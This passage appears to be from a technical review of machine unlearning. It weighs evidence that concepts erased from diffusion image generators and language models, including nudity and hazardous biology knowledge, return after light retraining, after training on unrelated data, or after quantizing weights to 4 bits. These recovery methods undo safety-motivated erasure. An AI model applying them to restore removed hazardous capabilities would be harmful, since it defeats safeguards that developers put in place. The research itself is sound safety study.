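| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no usable model |
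| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| ScissorHands | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

EraseDiff gives the clearest evidence of recovery. It had removed the celebrities and objects almost perfectly, but training on other things brought back most of the celebrities and nearly all of the objects. The high scores for SalUn on objects, and for SalUn and UCE on unsafe content, are weaker evidence because these methods had erased little of that content to begin with. The Iron Man scores come from only five prompts, so a rise of 0.100 amounts to a few pictures.

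Resurgence didn't need much training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of further training were enough for the detector to recognise them in 12% of pictures. With 1,000 steps but only 50 training pictures, it recognised them in 16%. The three methods tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave results similar to those on the older version. ESD's celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929, and UCE's stayed below 0.01.

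The study has no comparison with a model never trained on the erased concepts, but this matters little for the celebrities, because training on ten other people's faces can't teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a ready-made text encoder from CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. A famous name could therefore carry some information about the person's sex, age or hair, even in a generator never trained on pictures of them. Such hints are very unlikely to let a face recogniser identify 100 different people in 95% of their pictures. The missing comparison matters more for unsafe content, because a model never trained on violence might still combine people, knives and the colour red into a scene that the detector classifies as violent.

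The new pictures were also more closely related to the test than "unrelated" suggests. Their captions had the same form as the test prompts, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name. If ESD had partly damaged the model's response to prompts for celebrity portraits in general, training on ten new celebrities would be a good way to repair it. The model must still have retained the likenesses of the erased people, but the results don't show how often training on, say, landscapes would bring them back.

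### Why UCE resists

UCE did best under further training, although it did worst of all the methods in Lu and colleagues' search for an embedding, which recovered erased objects in 71% of pictures. UCE also had the harder test, because Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all the weights of the UCE models but trained only a small add-on to the others. When they trained only an add-on to the UCE models, they found no resurgence.

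The two results are consistent if UCE cuts only the link between a name and a face, which an optimised embedding can bypass. Training on other celebrities should not rebuild that link, because neither the name nor the face appears in the new data. A method can therefore resist resurgence very well without deleting the concept.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a related explanation, that directly editing the cross-attention layers is more stable than learning an edit through training. They also varied which weights ESD changed when it erased a single celebrity or Iron Man. Changing the cross-attention weights did the most to prevent resurgence, and changing all the other weights as well helped only a little more.

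Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found the same pattern in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a concept erased, starting with the subjects closest in meaning to that concept and moving in stages to more distant ones. The training pictures came from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, so that the original model's output couldn't leak into the training. They counted a concept as recovered when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and a CLIP score had nearly returned to its original level.

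Golf balls returned in the first stage of further training after erasure with ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention unchanged, but not until the fourth after ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention. UCE had failed to erase golf balls. Van Gogh's style returned in the sixth stage after ESD-u and did not return after ESD-x or UCE. Neither concept returned after Receler, which adds small erasing modules and trains them against adversarial prompts.

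Whether a concept counts as returning "not at all" depends on the threshold. After UCE erased Van Gogh's style, further training more than doubled recognition of it, from 11% to a peak of 24%, which still counts as no return. The early return of golf balls is weaker evidence than the return of the celebrities, because the subjects nearest to the concept came first in training. A model that had never seen a golf ball might learn something close to one from similar objects, and Aladawi and colleagues didn't test this by training such a model.

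### More concepts at once, and concepts nobody asked for

Developers often want to erase many concepts at once, so Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether erasing more concepts makes resurgence worse. With ESD, celebrities and objects returned more strongly when more of them had been erased. The number of erased concepts made no noticeable difference for the other six methods.

They also found that erased concepts sometimes appeared in response to prompts for something else. A model from which MACE had erased cars produced one when asked for an airplane. They call this incidental resurgence, and it was rare. In 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep, the highest rate was 0.77%, for SDD after erasing five objects. ESD, MACE and UCE stayed at or below 0.4%, and the other three methods showed none.

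Even these small rates may be too high. They count every prompt that produced an erased object after the new training but not before it. Any change to a model's weights alters some of its pictures, and classifiers make mistakes, so a few prompts would switch in this direction by chance. Counting the prompts that switched the other way would show how many, but the published table doesn't include them.

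### The linear analysis

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler diffusion model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix $W$. In this model a concept is a set of directions in the space of pictures, the subspace $\mathcal{C}$. The gradients of the new training, which determine how the weights change, span another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$. The analysis assumes that erasure was perfect, so that $P_{\mathcal{C}} W = 0$, where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a matrix that lies in the erased subspace. The main result is

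$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t\| \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{C})}$$

The left side is how strongly the new training pushes on the erased subspace. On the right, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two subspaces on a scale from 0 to 1. When the share of noise is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.01, the push is at least 2 × 0.71 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14.

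Another bound concerns how far the weights move in response. They move further if the new pictures vary little in the erased directions. When noise makes up a tenth of the picture, the bound is ten times higher for a direction with no variation than for one with a variance of 1, so a slight overlap could have a large effect.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' bound is too weak to support their conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap. They define $\gamma$ by the worst case, so it is zero if even one direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$. The lower bound on the push is then also zero.

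The assumption of perfect erasure causes a deeper problem. If $W$ contains no trace of the concept, nothing is left to resurge, and whatever later appears in the erased subspace is new learning. Calculating the gradient from the paper's loss also gives a push of exactly $2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ in each erased direction, whatever the new pictures show. If the pictures contain nothing in that direction, the model learns to remove anything it finds there as noise, which changes the weights without bringing the model any closer to drawing the concept.

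The analysis shows how new training can disturb an erased subspace, but it does not explain how a particular face comes back. The calculations by Hinton and Plaut and by Harvey and Stone fit the experiments better, because they start from a network that still contains the old information.

### Retraining on the concept itself

Liu and Zhang gave ESD and UCE two kinds of light retraining, using ten objects and five painters' styles. One kind reverses ESD's objective, so that the concept's name again pulls the picture towards the concept. The other is DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that ties a few pictures of a subject to a rare word. A classifier recognised the objects at these average rates:

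| Method | Unedited model | After erasure | Reversed objective | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

The paper's text reports 59.03% for UCE under the reversed objective, but the ten objects in its table average 48.80%. The figures for individual objects range from 2.75% for cassette players to 99.25% for French horns.

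Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts had stayed in the models almost intact. Neither test can show this, because both supply the concept and there is no comparison with a model that was never trained on it. The reversed objective needs a model that predicts what the concept should look like. Their notation indicates that this is the unedited original, although elsewhere they describe the signal as coming from within the erased model. The original is more likely, because an ESD model's own prediction for the concept's name leads away from the concept, and exaggerating that prediction would only strengthen the erasure. If so, the erased model was trained on the original's predictions, and the same training could have added the concept to a model that never had it.

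DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, and in the style tests its results were far higher than recovery could explain. The CLIP similarity for Caravaggio was 0.226 in the unedited model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. It isn't clear what a score that high measures, but the model can't have recovered it, because the unedited model scored much lower. DreamBooth can also damage what an erasure has left behind. With UCE, it lowered the recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

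Liu and Zhang timed one case in which retraining restored the erased concept in less than seven minutes. That speed matters to a developer worried about misuse, but it suggests the concept survived erasure only if a model never trained on that concept would take longer to learn it.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured how quickly Van Gogh's style returned after six erasure methods. With CeFlune, the method the paper proposes, the share of pictures without the style fell from 99% to 0% within 100 updates. With ESD, UCE and two other methods, it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, with a drop from 92% to 72.5%. Each update used a single picture, so a return within 100 updates is quick and may suggest that the style had only been suppressed. But the unedited model had generated the training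 pictures, and again there was no comparison with a model that had never been trained on the style.

### Recovery from six pictures

Polowczyk and colleagues gave the erased models less help. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* they started from six pictures of the erased concept, expanded them into 33 by passing them through the erased model and blending the results, and trained a small add-on. They measured success with a recovery score:

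$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{after retraining} - \text{after erasure}}{\text{unedited model} - \text{after erasure}}$$

A score of 0% means that retraining achieved nothing, and 100% means that the model drew the concept as often as before erasure. These are the results for five of the nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
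| ESD | 81% | 72% | 49% | 60% |
| SalUn | 85% | 62% | 51% | 8% |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 51% | 17% | 7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The score runs from the erased model to the unedited one, but a model never trained on the concept could fall anywhere between them. Needing only six pictures suggests recovery rather than new learning, though a model that can already generate towers, walls and pointed windows might not need many pictures to learn to generate churches.

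Polowczyk and colleagues included a partial substitute for the missing control. They retrained models on nude pictures of one sex and tested them on the other. After ESD, a detector found female breasts 39 times in 100 pictures of women. After retraining on men only, it found them 158 times, exactly as often as in the unedited model's pictures. The model can't have learned this from pictures of men. The detector is poor at telling the sexes apart, though, since it also reported female breasts 37 times in the unedited model's pictures of men. Even so, this test is better evidence that information survived than the recovery scores are, for the same reason that resurgence is.

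Low scores don't necessarily mean that a concept has been deleted. AdvUnlearn normally changes only the text encoder and leaves the U-Net, which draws the picture, as it was. The weights that drew parachutes before should therefore still be there, although Polowczyk and colleagues suggest that methods such as AdvUnlearn have replaced the original knowledge. Because the add-on went into the U-Net, AdvUnlearn's resistance shows how hard it is to work around a changed text encoder by modifying the U-Net.

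Erasing nudity with ScissorHands or EraseDiff badly damaged the model. Its score on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better) rose from 17 to 129 with ScissorHands and to 233 with EraseDiff. Models this damaged have trouble drawing anything. Results for both methods were very different in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, where objects erased with either method returned in over 99% of pictures after training on other things. The two studies used different settings and concepts, so the method alone is a poor predictor of whether an erased concept will return.

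### Newer image and video generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. FLUX.1 [dev], released by Black Forest Labs in 2024, is much larger and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. When Polowczyk and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity from it, the model still produced nudity 53.85% as often as before, so ESD was less effective than on the older model. Retraining on a few pictures then undid most of the effect, raising the figure to 94.24%, a recovery score of about 88%.

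Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, found that retraining brought back erased nudity. Averaged over six erasure methods, the share of test prompts that produced it rose from 7.6% to 50.5% in FLUX.1 [dev] and from 8.6% to 40.3% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their retraining copies the predictions of the unerased original, so it has the same weakness as a reversed objective. Still, the similar results suggest that easy retraining isn't peculiar to Stable Diffusion 1.4's older design.

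*BEND* (2026) studied individual pictures that a diffusion model had memorised. After the pictures were unlearned with either of two methods, further training on closely related pictures brought them back at the same rate. The equal rates can't show how much either model had kept, because a model that had never seen the pictures might have moved towards them just as fast.

No one seems to have run relearning tests on video generators. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extended concept erasure to text-to-video generators, where the concept has to stay out of every frame. The most informative test of such a model would be the least demanding one from the image studies, which is to train it on clips that leave the concept out and see whether the concept returns.

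## Recovery after further training in language models

A tester can erase many unrelated facts from a language model, retrain it on some of them and ask about the rest. Knowing the year one organisation was founded doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated battle, so if the model can again answer questions about the facts left out of retraining, the retraining can't have supplied those answers. Two churches or two portraits are seldom this independent of each other, so this design separates recovery from new learning better than most tests of image generators do.

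### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the design. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A model that has truly lost the founding year should end up with the same weights in either case, apart from chance differences between training runs. In symbols,

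$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model. But if retraining on unrelated facts brings the answer back, the mutual information can't have been zero.

Deeb and Roger tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on four collections of multiple-choice questions. The model had learned three of them in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth paired invented names with random birth years, which they first taught the model. They took five parts of 157 questions each from every collection, erased all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth.

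The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The main results cover runs that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. To measure recovery, Deeb and Roger divided the erased model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three collections from the original training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method.

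This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a ratio of 88% means a score of about 57% after further training. The model has then regained 32 of the original 40 points above chance, or 80%.

The results for the birth years were different. Most were still recoverable after RMU, but after the other two methods the ratio was below 35%, not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. If so, tests such as TOFU, which train a model on invented facts and then erase them, make unlearning look more effective than it is on ordinary knowledge.

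The birth-year test also included a control that most relearning tests lack, a model that had never learned the birth years. After the same retraining, that model reached at most 31.2%, and part of the excess over 25% probably comes from picking the best of several training settings. The high recovery after RMU therefore can't be new learning.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger checked that their test detects knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birth years stayed the same. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. A failed recovery is harder to interpret, because if a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not restore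 the others.

Later work with the same design has found almost complete recovery after some erasure methods and considerable resistance after others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, erased questions about computer security from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on 80% of them. Erasure with RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised accuracy on the remaining questions to 54.6%. After erasure with the best combination of methods, retraining raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge.

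Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which a model's internal activity varies. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Ordinary unlearning shifts the activity mostly along these directions, and retraining readily shifts it back. In a simplified, nearly linear model, the share of a shift that retraining reverses is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

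where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of a shift in one direction, it reverses only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The resistant methods work mainly in such low-variance directions. By this formula every shift reverses eventually, so resistance within a fixed number of steps isn't proof of deletion. Xiao and colleagues argue separately, though, that retraining updates in the low-variance directions largely cancel each other out.

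### Reversibility and collateral damage

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ask two things about each case of unlearning: whether retraining restores the erased material, and whether the model lost other material too. Let $E(\theta, S)$ be a model's accuracy on a set $S$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights at the start, after unlearning and after relearning. The two losses are

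$$\Delta_u(S) = E(\theta_0,S) - E(\theta_u,S), \qquad \Delta_r(S) = E(\theta_0,S) - E(\theta_r,S)$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large for both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero for the forget set. These two distinctions give four regimes, though Xu and colleagues set no thresholds for "large" or "close to zero".

The main experiments used Yi-6B, which had to unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had to unlearn mathematical problems. Further experiments repeated parts of the work on Llama models and on Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. The six main methods were gradient ascent, NPO, versions of both that protect the retain set, and training on random labels. RMU and three other methods served as a further check. Models received either a single unlearning request or a series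 of up to 100.

In the relearning test, the amount of training material matched the size of the forget set, so that the test didn't turn into full retraining. The material came from the forget set itself, from the retain set or from unrelated text. The table gives an example of each regime from Yi-6B, with accuracy before unlearning, after it and after relearning:

| Regime | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
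|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, small steps | 78.9 → 48.9 → 79.8 | 65.5 → 58.6 → 64.6 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large steps | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Seemingly irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent on selected weights, 50 requests | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

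The last row used unrelated text for relearning, while the others used the forget set.

Xu and colleagues apply these categories loosely. They class single requests as not catastrophic, but one request using gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy on both sets by about a sixth. They also cite a run with NPO as easily reversible, although relearning left its forget accuracy almost unchanged (71.6% before and 71.2% after).

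A low score on the forget set doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost those particular texts. On abstracts and code, accuracy is presumably the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and a model that had never seen these texts would still predict many of them. A score near zero therefore points to a broken model. When relearning repairs the model, it restores general language ability along with any memory of the texts, and the study can't separate the two because it didn't include a model that was never trained on them.

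Relearning on the forget set also trains the model on the same texts used to test it. In some runs, accuracy ended above its original level, at up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's internal organisation. A simpler explanation is that the model had extra training on the test material, and they could have checked this by giving the original model the same training.

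### Which material restores most

For one damaged version of Yi-6B, Xu and colleagues varied the amount and source of the relearning material. The model's forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 0%. The table shows how far it returned, with amounts given as a share of the forget set's size:

| Amount | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
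| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on the forget set restores far more per sample than training on the retain set. A tenth of the forget set restores more than a sample of retain-set text six times as large. Memorising that tenth can't explain a score of 67% on the whole forget set. But training on unrelated text eventually raised the score almost as high, which suggests that much of the recovery was the return of ordinary language ability.

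Rephrased prompts, prompts designed to get around restrictions, and five worked examples from the forget set all left this model's accuracy at 0.03% or less. Testing only with these changes to the input would not have revealed what retraining recovered.

### Comparing the activity before and after

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of reversibility inside the models. They ran the same texts through the original, unlearned and relearned versions and recorded the activity at every layer. For each layer of the original model they found the two directions in which activity varied most, then measured how far the average activity had moved in that plane:

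$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{(\Delta a_i)^2 + (\Delta b_i)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\Delta a_i$ and $\Delta b_i$ are the movements of layer $i$ along the two directions. A layer that moved 3 in one direction and 4 in the other contributes a distance of 5.

Another measure is the angle between the main directions of variation before and after unlearning. Centred kernel alignment compares which texts a layer represents similarly before and after unlearning, with 1 meaning the same pattern. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

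After a single unlearning request, all these measures stayed close to their original values. After 100 requests carried out by gradient ascent, they depended on the size of the training steps. With small steps, the distance $D$ rose to about 10 and fell to about 2 after relearning. With steps ten times as large, it rose to 133 and fell only to 105, and the model's abilities did not return. The distance measured before relearning predicted which model would recover, but accuracy did not, because it was very low in both cases.

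This distance predicts recovery much less well across methods and models. The version of Yi-6B in the table of relearning material had a distance of 31.7 and recovered fully, while another version, which Xu and colleagues class as seemingly irreversible, had a distance of only 11.8. A Llama model that had unlearned with NPO recovered poorly at a distance of 1.3. Xu and colleagues limit the prediction to a fixed relearning protocol, and even then one can't tell from the distance whether the change destroyed information or only rearranged it.

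### The case that seemed irreversible

Ideal unlearning would be irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues didn't find such unlearning in their main experiments, where further training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest by combining gradient ascent and a retain loss with WAGLE, a technique that restricts unlearning to the most influential weights.

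The WAGLE models were trained further only on retain-set or unrelated text, never on the forget set. The retain-set test used half the usual amount of text, and forget accuracy rose from 37.8% to 46.9%. This partial recovery is weak evidence of irreversibility, because a similar amount of text had also restored only part of the performance in the model that later recovered fully.

The test with unrelated text is more impressive. It used the full amount, but the model regained fewer than 4 of the 51 points it had lost, whereas the model damaged by gradient ascent had regained 66 of 79. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B also recovered only slightly after WAGLE. So the forgetting seems to resist indirect retraining.

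In the same run, however, accuracy on the retain set, which unlearning should leave intact, fell by 14 points, more than a fifth of its original value. The unlearning withstood one limited test, and Xu and colleagues hedge their claim with "seemingly". It is premature to call the forgetting irreversible until someone retrains these models on part of the forget set and tests them on the rest.

### Shared sentence form

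Unrelated training can restore knowledge because unlearning changed the weights only slightly, as in Harvey and Stone's small networks. It can also restore knowledge by undoing a suppression that covers a whole class of questions. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) ran early tests in which the retraining text gave no direct information about the test questions. In one, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. The natural explanation seemed to be that the descriptions and the passage shared a topic.

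Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that shared sentence form matters more for recovery than shared subject matter. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU test. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, while the other used the same wording as the test questions to ask for the names of different authors.

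They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The questions in the same wording scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

Under all three unlearning methods, training on questions in the same wording restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions in the same wording brought names back within a few updates. The questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the authors' names, sometimes next to the birthplace. The questions in the same wording contained none of the missing names, so the model must have kept them.

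Yoon and colleagues attribute the recovery to which words unlearning suppresses. The answers in the forget set all begin with something like "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. Unlearning therefore reduces the probability of the repeated opening more than that of the names. Retraining on other authors restores the opening, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name.

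This suggests that varying the wording of the questions before unlearning could help. With paraphrased questions, the opening and the names lost probability about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, relearning no longer recovered the names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. But the relearning set still used the original wording, so a more varied set might have recovered the names.

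Yoon and colleagues' other evidence for the role of sentence form is weaker. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had seemed to show that models recover more erased knowledge when the retraining text is closer to it in topic. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so some models were trained more than others. Once they equalised the training, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared, and for Harry Potter even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the books. They attribute this to sentence form too, because the two texts had close similarity scores, 0.18 for the placeholder and 0.19 for the text about the books. But their measure counts characters, so any two passages will show some similarity. Recovery after training on placeholder text looks more like a general repair of the model than an effect of sentence form.

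### Storing the weights at lower precision

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that protect the retain set (the data whose knowledge the model should keep), the full-precision models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% at 4 bits per weight. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did at full precision.

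In its simplest form, the procedure rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.234 to 0.226. At 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values become 0.2 and the change vanishes. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values stay apart, at about 0.231 and 0.225. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation: when this happens to enough weights, the rounded unlearned model becomes almost the same as the rounded original.

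This is unusually direct evidence of suppression because simple rounding uses only the unlearned model's weights. Any knowledge in the rounded model must already have been in those weights.

More recent work has found that rounding a model's weights has smaller effects. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculated that unlearning typically changed each weight by between 1/828 and 1/47 of the rounding step. Yet rounding restored at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Most of the methods whose effects survived rounding had little effect to begin with, and on average these methods lowered accuracy on the forget set by 1.6 points.

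Several newer methods withstand rounding better. After rounding to 4 bits, a model unlearned with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 9 points higher on knowledge of the forgotten news articles but 5 points lower on the forgotten books. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) greatly increases resistance by adjusting only about 0.1% of a model's parameters.

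If a model's forgetting survives rounding of its weights, the changes to those weights were large enough to withstand it, but the knowledge may still be there. Xu and colleagues rounded their damaged version of Yi-6B to 4 bits, and its accuracy on the forget set stayed at 0%. Relearning on that set still brought accuracy back to 78%.

### What general competence can explain

A model may relearn erased material quickly because it is generally competent or knows related things, whether or not it kept the material. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, though it had never been trained on the answers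 to those questions. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, and a relearning test on them would have counted the improvement as recovery.

Measured recovery also depends on how a multiple-choice test is scored. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, or to the full answers. When Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology, accuracy returned to its old level with letter scoring but not with full-answer scoring, especially after unlearning with NPO. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a regained ability to handle the test format.

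These findings weaken several results. Xu and colleagues saw the strongest recoveries in models that had lost nearly all their abilities, so general repair of the models could explain much of the recovery. Deeb and Roger's 88% recovery is more secure because they chose questions whose answers reveal little about each other. But for knowledge from the original training, they had no comparison model that had never been trained on it.

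Their result for RMU and random birth years still holds, because a model that had never learned those years stayed close to chance. The finding that authors' names return in TOFU also holds, because the patterns that Feng and colleagues found can help a model choose among four options but can hardly produce an invented author's exact full name.

Recovery through rounding is still evidence of suppression, but the 83% figure may include knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues' retain set for the Harry Potter novels consisted of fan-written pages about the same books, so even a model retrained without the novels could have answered some of the questions.

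An experiment by Łucki and others, which Feng and colleagues cite, is open to a similar doubt. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so whatever the model had used to answer them before unlearning was still in its weights. Some of those answers, though, may have come from general biology.

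## What remains inside a model after erasure

Researchers with full access to an erased model can compare its internal activity with the original model's. This requires no further training, so the erased model can't relearn the concept during the test. But some methods copy activity from the original model into the erased one, so part of what reappears may come from the original model.

### Neurons that push against the answer

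If unlearning deletes a fact, the neurons that supported the answer should support it less. If unlearning adds an inhibitor, as in the tiny network described earlier, those neurons should support the answer as much as before while other neurons start to oppose it.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference in two language models with about three billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They gave each neuron an influence score for a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$:

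$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer. The fraction is the slope, or how fast that probability changes as the activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 2 scores +0.2 if the slope is 0.1, so it supports the answer, and −0.2 if the slope is −0.1, so it opposes the answer.

A neuron has one score for each token of the question. Yang and colleagues took the highest and the lowest, then compared them before and after unlearning:

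$$D^+ = \max A_{\text{before}} - \max A_{\text{after}}, \qquad D^- = \min A_{\text{before}} - \min A_{\text{after}}$$

$D^+$ measures how much support a neuron has lost, and $D^-$ measures how much opposition it has gained, both averaged over the forget set. In the tiny network, setting the weight to 0 gives $D^+ = 1$ and $D^- = 0$, while adding the inhibitor gives $D^+ = 0$ and $D^- = 1$.

The real models looked more like the second case. Yang and colleagues added up the largest changes and found that, for most unlearning methods, opposition grew more than support fell. They call the opposing neurons spurious unlearning neurons. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that compute queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the others, while support fell only in the last layers.

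The measure Yang and colleagues use exaggerates this contrast because it counts lost support only until support reaches zero, while opposition can grow without limit. Even complete deletion could therefore produce a smaller total than a strong inhibitor. The share of the original support that disappeared would be more informative than comparing the two totals.

The researchers also didn't switch off the opposing neurons to see whether the answers returned. In mice, silencing the cells that were active during extinction brought the fear back, which is stronger evidence of suppression than a score based on slopes.

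A further check supports their interpretation. They used a technique called the logit lens to translate the activity at each layer directly into word probabilities, then compared the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model that lacked the fact, the correct answer should have the higher probability about half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, it did so only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. To rank the correct answer lower so consistently, the model must contain some information about which answer is correct. This shows that the model differs from one that never learned the fact, but it doesn't prove that the original memory survived, because the information might come from the unlearning itself, which trains the model against those answers.

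### Preventing new opposition

Yang and colleagues then tried to make unlearning remove support without adding opposition. Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-} \sum_{(x,y) \in F} \bigl(A_i^{(t-1)} - A_i^{(t)}\bigr)^2$$

$I^-$ is the set of items with negative influence, $F$ the forget set, $t$ the training step and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes in negative influence, so training must lower the answer's probability mainly by reducing support. To save computation, the method scores individual weights here instead of neurons.

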